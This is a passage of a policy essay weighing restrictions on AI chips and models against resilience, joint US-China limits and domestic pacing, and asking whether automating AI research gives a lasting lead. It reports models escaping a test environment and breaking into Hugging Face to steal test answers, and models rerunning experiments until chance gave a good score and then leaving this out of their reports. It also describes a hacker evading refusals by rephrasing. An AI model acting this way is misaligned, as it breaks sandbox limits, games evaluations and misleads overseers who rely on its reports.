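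Even with conditions attached, a host government might seize a data centre or steal from it, as Aschenbrenner fears. Carnegie gives precedents for both: Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956, and Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Lawfare warns that policymakers may have no way to correct a mistake once chips have left the country.

Advocates of conditions can answer that the threat of losing the next generation of chips should deter a government that expects to need new ones for years. That threat would do much less to deter a government that believed its existing cluster was enough to build an automated AI researcher, and such a government would have the most to gain from cheating. A coalition worried about this could keep the largest clusters at home and still use Heim's conditions for smaller data centres that only run models.

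### Using the time before abilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), Toner shares many of the fears behind the restriction. She accepts that AI could help people attack infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some would try, and that existing defences could not reliably stop them. But she disagrees that only strict, indefinite limits on access would be enough. Her main example of this view is the plan by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

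Toner objects that although each new frontier model tends to cost more than the last, other developers can soon match its abilities for much less. Within a couple of years, she writes, a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip. Because frontier models are so expensive, a policy can target them by watching the few largest projects. But the ability to engineer smallpox in a garage remains dangerous however old the model is, and the number of people a government must watch keeps growing. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin by guarding enrichment plants and end by investigating anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

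Toner calls the period between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They might help power companies rework their security, use the best models to build defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor disease, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as illustrations and says she isn't an expert in either field. She also favours lengthening the buffer through limited delays in releasing dangerous abilities and through better forecasts, so that work on defences can start sooner.

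Toner's distinction is hard to apply to automated AI research. For now it is a frontier ability that needs enormous clusters, and she thinks chip controls can realistically reduce the number of organisations able to build them. But once somebody has achieved it, matching that level will probably become cheaper every year. Her argument therefore only slightly weakens the case for a restriction meant to gain a few years' lead over China, but it is a much stronger objection to one meant to keep the ability from small states and terrorists permanently. Even then, the number of chips would matter, because a group that could run one artificial researcher would be far weaker than a state that could run millions.

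Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object more broadly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that states can easily afford the training. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures on rising costs suggest that this is too optimistic about small states, at least at the frontier. But their main complaint is that a strategy of denial is brittle, because one leak can defeat it and a government that relied on secrecy may have neglected the measures that would have limited the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that having few developers creates weaknesses. When most applications depend on the same model, one flaw exposes them all, as when worms attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only researchers at a few companies would have the deep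 access that safety work requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making harm less likely when something goes wrong and limiting it when it occurs. Many of their proposals, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, would fit any strategy. Others, such as encouraging competition and open-weight models, conflict directly with the restriction. They admit that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course, though nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

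Events in 2026 tested these ideas. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access only to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as differential access. Such an arrangement could help because, as Ball observed in his newsletter Hyperdimensional (*Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*), companies that maintain software have a clear incentive to find and fix its flaws, while governments, sellers of hacking services and criminals have more complicated incentives.

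The security expert Alex Stamos told Platformer, in *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that defenders had a buffer of about six months before open-weight models caught up. An American competitor took only weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* judged it almost as capable as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack. Restricting foreign developers would not have prevented that.

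By June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, the core of the proposed coalition, were urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) supports their warning with the case of a hacker of limited skill in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker got past these refusals by rewording his requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren concludes that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems, because a model cannot distinguish legitimate security work from crime without information about the user's intent.

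The same problem can hurt defenders. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with American models, but their safeguards blocked the malicious code it needed them to examine, so it used China's GLM 5.2 instead. This is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defence, though American companies could fix much of this by giving verified defenders fuller access.

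People drew different lessons from the break-in. In the Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called attempts at control futile and said policy should turn to defence. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), Toner proposed regularly testing the best models that companies use internally, perhaps every quarter, and suggested learning from the regulators who work inside large banks. Her proposal would also suit a coalition that wanted to keep development to itself, since its laboratories would hold the most dangerous systems.

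Toner has supported some kinds of denial. In May 2025, she told Congress that chip controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of becoming one (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025). A year later, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she urged AI companies to protect their weights and research methods better, and asked the government to clarify how far companies could vet and monitor their staff. She warned against concentrating on distillation, which can speed up a competitor's work but cannot copy a whole model. Measures aimed only at distillation might burden ordinary customers and divert resources from more serious threats.

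Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, still opposed denial as the main defence after Mythos. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that denial could delay wide access to dangerous abilities by a few months at most. A longer delay would require licences for model releases, limits on open-weight models and perhaps controls on researchers' movements. They asked advocates of denial to say in advance how far they would go. The concern is reasonable, since Lawfare reports that some officials floated highly restrictive licensing after Mythos. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip controls as a modest measure on which reasonable people can differ, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

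Supporters of the restriction have a strong reply where defences take longer to build than the buffer lasts. Lawfare suggests that a few weeks might have been enough for defenders to respond to Mythos, but vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take much longer. If an open-weight model can match a dangerous biological ability six months after it first appears, and a vaccine takes three years, then a vaccine begun when the ability appears will be two and a half years late. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a biological attack also requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can begin restricting the first two now. Toner admits that her strategy might fail if several threats arrived together or the defences proved too difficult. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape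 human control.

Resilience and the restriction could reinforce each other. Chip controls might slow the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open-weight models, giving hospitals and power companies more time to prepare. Zelikow and colleagues' coalition could use its own frontier models to work out which defences to build first. But governments can neglect resilience because it takes longer. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that Washington and the industry are already putting heavy resources into restricting access while underfunding long-term cyber defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because a president can restrict a few companies by executive order, whereas protecting schools, hospitals and power grids requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies.

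## The case for limits that bind rivals and the United States alike

The restriction and the alternatives described so far leave American companies largely free to keep building more capable AI. Other critics agree with supporters of the restriction that the technology is too dangerous to spread, but think it is also too dangerous for the United States and its allies to build, at least at the current pace. They want limits that China and the United States would both follow.

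### Racing towards a system nobody can control

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei's proposal for an "entente" in the month it appeared. Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and he argues that companies will probably build it before anyone knows how to control it. He also argues that if the United States and its allies expanded their AI projects quickly, China would almost certainly do the same, and both sides would cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes.

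He bases this on the state of safety research. He writes that most of it trains models not to say harmful things, which may leave their underlying goals unchanged. He adds that regulators of other dangerous technologies require quantitative evidence of safety. The accepted chance of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor, for instance, is below 0.0001% a year. He wants AGI developers to meet a similar standard before they build anything.

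A lead may still be worth having even if no one knows how to control AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that losing control of AGI would do the United States 100 units of harm, that a China in control of AGI would do it 40, and that any other outcome would do none. Assume too that the United States would win a race, and that the risk of losing control is the same whoever builds the system. At a 50% risk, racing has an expected harm of 50. Holding back has an expected harm of zero if China stops too and 70 if China goes ahead, so it is the better choice only if China has more than about a 29% chance of stopping. At a 10% risk, that threshold rises to about 78%. It falls to zero only if loss of control is certain.

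Supporters of the restriction reply that the leader can reduce the risk by using its lead to work on safety. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Such a lead would be very useful if the missing safety work took one year, but if it took twenty, the leader would eventually have to give up the lead or build the system before the work was finished.

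Tegmark's argument applies only to systems that nobody can control. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use to achieve specific goals. In a later statement against an American crash programme to build AGI, he argued that tool AI would strengthen the country's defence and reinforce its leadership. He therefore accepts that a lead in controllable AI is worth having. Automated AI research is hard to classify this way, because even a controllable AI researcher could help design an uncontrollable successor.

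He proposes instead that, without waiting for a treaty, the United States and China each adopt safety standards that keep their own companies from building AGI, just as each already regulates medicines and aircraft for its own benefit. They would then press other countries to do the same. This requires no inspections at first, but both governments must see AGI as a threat to themselves. A government that thought the risk was only 10% might regulate its companies strictly and still run a secret military project.

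The Future of Life Institute has since gathered more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely, and strong public support for letting them.

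### A halt enforced by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty for such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It would be run by an executive council that at first consisted only of the United States and China. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that set the detailed rules.

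Training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations would be illegal. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling is a hundredth of the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Some existing models exceed that ceiling, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train.

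To enforce the ceiling, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, even at full speed, would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A developer could therefore do little frontier training on a cluster small enough to hide.

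The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a legal training run after four years could match one that would have taken 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start. They think governments could enforce this ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is probably the hardest part to verify, because a few researchers can work without the conspicuous power use of a large data centre.

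Members of the agreement would deny other countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project. Outsiders would face much the same treatment if development were restricted to the United States and its close allies, but any country could join this agreement, and its ban on frontier training would apply to the United States as much as to India. Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect an agreement covering only the United States and China would fail, probably within a couple of years, as the next closest developer caught up.

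They concede that their plan would give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and create tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they cite Amodei's own estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe. In the example above, a 10% risk justifies restraint only if China is very likely to stop too, which is a good reason to want an agreement with inspections.

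Verification would work only while frontier training needed thousands of specialised chips. It would also be much easier if the halt began before anyone trained a system that could do most AI research. After that, inspectors would have to police how people ran existing models as well as how they trained new ones. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code by June 2026, so there may not be much time left.

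Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its owner. A leader who believed this would have little reason to cheat on a halt, but one who thought his own scientists could control the system would have a great deal to gain.

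### A slower pace for both countries

The nonprofit AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario that predicted dire outcomes from AI development. In July 2026, the group released *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario showing what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two countries would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new chips. They would also track down existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, training would stop during the negotiations, probably with checks that data centres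 were only running existing models. It would then resume under a limit on capability that both countries raised at the same rate.

In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the best human experts. Companies would keep these systems in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. They would use the systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. The plan partly answers Tegmark's argument, because it relies on confining AI systems whose goals may be wrong. The contributor accepts that the same precautions would not contain a superintelligence.

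Plan A would spread the technology much more widely than the restriction would. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says several companies in several countries should reach similar levels so nobody builds an overwhelming lead. Frontier developers would publish their training methods, which would help outsiders find dangerous practices. If the agreement collapsed, the computing capacity added under it would be destroyed, possibly through switches controlled by the other side. Neither country could therefore use the agreement to build up its strength and then leave.

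The group assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could, and calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This estimate matters a great deal because anyone running such a project could also read the published methods. The contributor gives the estimate as one reason not to delay for too long. Another is that arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, for example, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

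*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. Each government could see what the other was doing, but they might still disagree about when to raise the limit. MIRI's draft settles this by keeping its limits in place unless the council agrees to change them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that an American president could not order everything the scenario requires. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear the companies' objections.

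The contributor gives two reasons why China might agree. Its leaders share some American worries about disruption and catastrophe, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. But the further behind China is, the more the United States would give up by accepting a tie. Supporters of the restriction could argue that Washington should therefore keep its lead and use it to get better terms.

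Chinese leaders may also not be very worried about superintelligence. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that they don't really believe in it and would accept models one or two years behind America's while they put AI into robots, drones and missiles. If so, they would see little need for an agreement, though they would give up relatively little by accepting a limit on the most advanced models. Friedman points out that AI could further concentrate power in the party-state, which might make them want more capable models.

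### Preparing to slow down at home

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies, asks for much less than MIRI or Plan A. It asks for the means to pace automated AI research but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

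Almost 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed the open letter, according to an early count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, from the newsletter thezvi. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Dean Ball, the critic of export controls, had joined OpenAI by then and signed too. He thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Nate Soares of MIRI considered the letter too mild, and said that engineers who disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse would close it at once.

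A person can sign this letter and still support the restriction. Amodei signed it, and Willison (2026) notes that around the same time Amodei was warning about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than America's. He could consistently want both to keep China behind and to have the means to slow everyone down later.

The letter is better evidence that people inside the companies are worried than of how large the danger is. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which presents IFP's proposals, finds good support for the claim that AI research is quickly becoming automated, but less for the claims that automation will greatly speed up progress or create severe risks. IFP still recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, in case governments come to need one.

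The week after the letter appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out what the American government could do without waiting for China. They belong to the AI Futures Project, and they call these proposals tentative. The government could:

- pause improvements to frontier models for a time, for instance by making companies use all their compute to serve customers;
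- require companies to spend perhaps 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety work whose code and results they publish;
- let companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- set a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

Lifland and colleagues think a limit on risk would be the best system if the government could run it well, because it would let companies move faster when they had good evidence of safety. But nobody can measure such risks precisely. Their example limit, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, would also allow a risk of more than 11% over a year.

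These measures would be easier to verify than a treaty, since auditors would be checking American companies under American law. Lifland and colleagues argue that the measures would also slow China, because its developers would have weaker American models to distil and fewer good ideas to steal. That holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if American companies paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Domestic pacing would therefore use up the lead that chip controls are supposed to create. That is a drawback, but using up the lead is the only way to gain time for the safety work that supporters of the restriction promise.

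In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). A few days earlier, state lawmakers behind several AI safety laws had urged the companies to coordinate among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). One of the letter's signers at OpenAI pointed out that competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, so even voluntary coordination would probably need the government's help.

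### Keeping the means from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, would rely on threats of sabotage to keep the great powers from dominating one another, but would have them cooperate to deny advanced AI to terrorists. It proposes controls on chips, model weights and the models themselves, and would have companies that offer AI services check who is using the most dangerous abilities.

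Like the restriction, this plan aims to keep the technology from non-state groups, but it treats China as a partner in doing so. It has a precedent in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty while building thousands of nuclear weapons to aim at each other.

Joint denial would need much less verification than a halt. China would have to prove only that its chips and weights were not reaching terrorists, not that it had stopped training frontier models. It would have its own reason to comply, since an engineered virus released anywhere could spread to China. The main worry would be carelessness, because a theft from one badly protected Chinese or American laboratory could defeat the effort. The two governments might also hesitate to tell each other where their chips were, since under this strategy each would be threatening to sabotage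 the other's data centres.

The hardest thing to ask of the Chinese government would be to stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of models with dangerous abilities. Terrorists could download those weights, so a ban would reduce a danger that China shares with everyone else. But China would also give up a commercial advantage, because open release helps its companies win users abroad. The United States would be asking for this while barring the same companies from buying the best American chips.

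## Does being first to automate AI research give a lasting advantage?

The restriction can give the coalition only lead time over China. If a few months' lead makes no lasting difference, the coalition would give up sales and goodwill for very little. Supporters think such a lead would make an enormous difference because they expect AI systems to speed up AI research, so that whoever automates it first can keep widening their lead over everyone else.

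### The feedback and its brakes

AI systems that do AI research can build better AI researchers by improving training methods, since more efficient methods yield more capable systems from the same chips. Such gains are already large. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

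Feedback of this kind doesn't have to run away. Suppose a laboratory's methods become 10% more efficient while its staff and chips stay the same. If it then adds improvements more than 10% faster than before, its percentage growth rate rises and progress accelerates by itself. At exactly 10%, growth continues at a steady percentage rate, and below 10% it slows down. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as

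ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> + ε<sub>Ȧ,C</sub> × ε<sub>C,A</sub> > 1

Here A is the efficiency of the methods, Ȧ is the rate at which it improves, and C is the capability of the AI systems. Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity in its subscript when the second rises by 1%. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ε<sub>Ȧ,A</sub> is well below 1, because people find the easy improvements first. The product of the other two elasticities measures how much AI contributes to its own improvement, and this product has to make up the shortfall below 1.

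According to a rough estimate from September 2026, AI was not yet speeding up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. That would require each extra point on a capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI to raise research productivity by about 15%. Since coding agents appeared, the increase had been around 9% per point, though it was rising.

Limited compute constrains how much automation can speed up AI research. However many automated researchers a laboratory has, they must still test their ideas on its chips, and some ideas can be tested only in large, slow experiments. A better training method also doesn't produce more capable AI researchers until someone uses it to train a new model. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered its estimate of the chance of a very sudden acceleration.

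Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much such constraints reduce the speedup. If better methods and more training compute have each supplied half of past progress, a laboratory would have to improve its methods three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress without adding compute any faster. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding better methods, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to roughly ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. On this reasoning, researchers who work ten times faster only double the pace of progress.

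### What a six-month lead is worth

In a hypothetical example, one laboratory is six months behind another. The leader automates its research, and its overall progress becomes five times faster. (Its researchers would have to speed up far more than fivefold to achieve this.) The follower does the same six months later. After two years the leader runs short of chips or ideas and returns to the old pace, and the follower does so six months after that. The table shows each laboratory's progress in months of work at the old pace.

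| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 66 | 36 | 30 |
| 24 | 126 | 96 | 30 |
| 30 | 132 | 126 | 6 |

The follower reaches every level of capability exactly six months after the leader. The capability gap between them grows to the equivalent of thirty months of work at the old pace, stays there while both laboratories move quickly, and shrinks back to six months when progress slows. A short lead is therefore worth a lot during rapid progress and much less afterwards. The gap would keep widening only if the pace kept rising, as it would with self-sustaining acceleration.

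The calendar gap could change too. A follower with fewer chips might speed up only threefold, and would then fall further behind each month by what used to be two months of work. Chip controls could therefore turn a temporary advantage into a growing one. But a follower that copied the leader's methods or stole its weights would catch up.

### Tests on bounded tasks

The outcome in this example depends on how much AI speeds up research. AI systems are already much better than people at some well-defined parts of the work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026.

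In another experiment, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

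Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from coding, using eight open-ended problems on topics such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments with up to 40 hours of chip time on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt at each problem was the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

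This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same trend held inside frontier laboratories, a follower whose models were six months behind would need four times as much compute to get the same value from its experiments. Better models would then work like extra chips, and a coalition with both would multiply the two advantages.

Other results from the same test are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no sign of accelerating. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the problems without the scoring method, because real research rarely has a clear score. The models were roughly half as efficient in that version, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

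They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by originality and found none with a genuinely new component. The models only tuned, combined or modified existing methods. The human experts did the same, so the result may reflect the small budget as much as any limit on AI.

### Whole research projects

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which two models had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by adapting earlier methods, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

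The models, Sol and Fable, both repeated near-identical training runs until a run scored better by chance. Sol's write-up left this out, and Fable's mentioned it only in passing. A laboratory that relied on such models for research would have to check all their work, which would take up some of the time saved.

Newer models that had probably seen the published paper during training still failed to match its results. Knowing a method is evidently not enough to make it work, which should slow a follower that steals research papers but lacks good engineers.

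*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses two case studies in which agents tried to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute, and they did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

An AI system can therefore be superhuman at many steps of research and still fail at a whole project. Part of the explanation may be that some improvements require much deeper insight than others. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* takes its examples from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In 2024 a human contributor developed Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's weights during training, and cut the training time by 21%. Muon came from original mathematical work, and tuning the existing method would not have produced it. If AI systems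 can find only shallow improvements, they will speed up a laboratory's research only until those run out.

Anthropic replies that deep ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also finds that Claude's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the sample includes only moments when the researchers had done badly, these figures are evidence that the models' judgement is improving, but not that it is better than the researchers'.

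METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures an entire laboratory, which avoids the problem of choosing representative tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and about 80% of the current acceleration was tentatively attributed to AI. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal a year of progress at the old pace.

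The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Even so, the estimate is better evidence about real research programmes than any test with a 40-hour budget, and it suggests that AI can speed up a laboratory substantially while people still choose the direction of research.

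### Forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's estimate. They forecast when a company would rather use only AI for its research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

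The forecasters read METR's figures as meaning that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They have not settled on why the model was so wrong. Their simpler extrapolations put the replacement of human researchers between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These assume that recent trends will continue, and one company's heavily redacted data prompted the whole revision. The forecasts are a good reason to prepare for rapid automation, but a government shouldn't plan around a particular month.

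The advantage also depends heavily on how complete the automation is. Jaffe and Sherburn put their own results into Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that if AI directed all the research, acceleration would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions about the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, acceleration would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So a laboratory that automated 90% of its work might gain much less than one that automated all of it.

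### Inventing a technology and using it

A country gains power from better AI only by using it. In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that countries tend to adopt general-purpose technologies slowly. These are technologies that nearly every industry can use, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They affect military power broadly but after a long delay, and much of the effect comes indirectly, through a more productive economy. They favour armed forces that can draw on strong civilian industry.

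Electricity is their main example. Factory owners first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor, which gained them little. The big improvements in American factories came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations, once owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors.

Ding applies similar reasoning to economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because American industry spread machine tools and trained many mechanical engineers.

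Britain tried to keep a general advantage by restricting exports. From 1774 it banned the export of machinery for making cotton and linen cloth, and it forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed for America having memorized the designs. By the end of 1790 he had helped open a water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island, 19 years after Richard Arkwright founded his mill at Cromford in England. Britain let skilled workers leave from 1824 and repealed the machinery ban in 1843.

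The ban failed to keep the technology in Britain, but Britain did not lose its lead as a result. On the eve of the First World War it still exported more cotton cloth than any other country. It had more experienced workers, larger markets and a network of specialised firms, none of which Slater could take with him. This supports Ding and Dafoe's view that using a technology well matters more than being the only country to have it.

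AI is harder to copy than textile machinery in one way and easier in another. Slater could have his machines built from local wood and iron, whereas a follower in AI needs scarce chips. But a thief can copy a model's weights exactly, while Slater had to work from memory.

The larger difference is that an AI laboratory can use a better AI system for its own research the day the system is ready, on computers it already runs, without waiting for anyone to rebuild a factory. The forty-year delay in adopting electricity is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI research will adopt AI. AI systems might also help other organisations adopt them, for instance by rewriting a bank's old software.

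Much of Ding and Dafoe's argument still holds outside AI laboratories. An army needs equipment and training before it can fight differently, and hospitals need permits, buildings and staff who trust the new tools. Cunningham and colleagues account for this by distinguishing a narrow ability to improve AI from a broad ability to do economically valuable work. AI systems could improve quickly at AI research without improving the rest of the economy nearly as fast. Hacking is a likely exception, because an attacker can use new software immediately.

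If adoption turns out to be the slow step, the coalition should concentrate on helping its own industries and armed forces use AI well. It could do this while restricting foreign development, but the secrecy that Aschenbrenner recommends might prevent it if laboratories responded by reserving their best models for internal research.

### Making the advantage last

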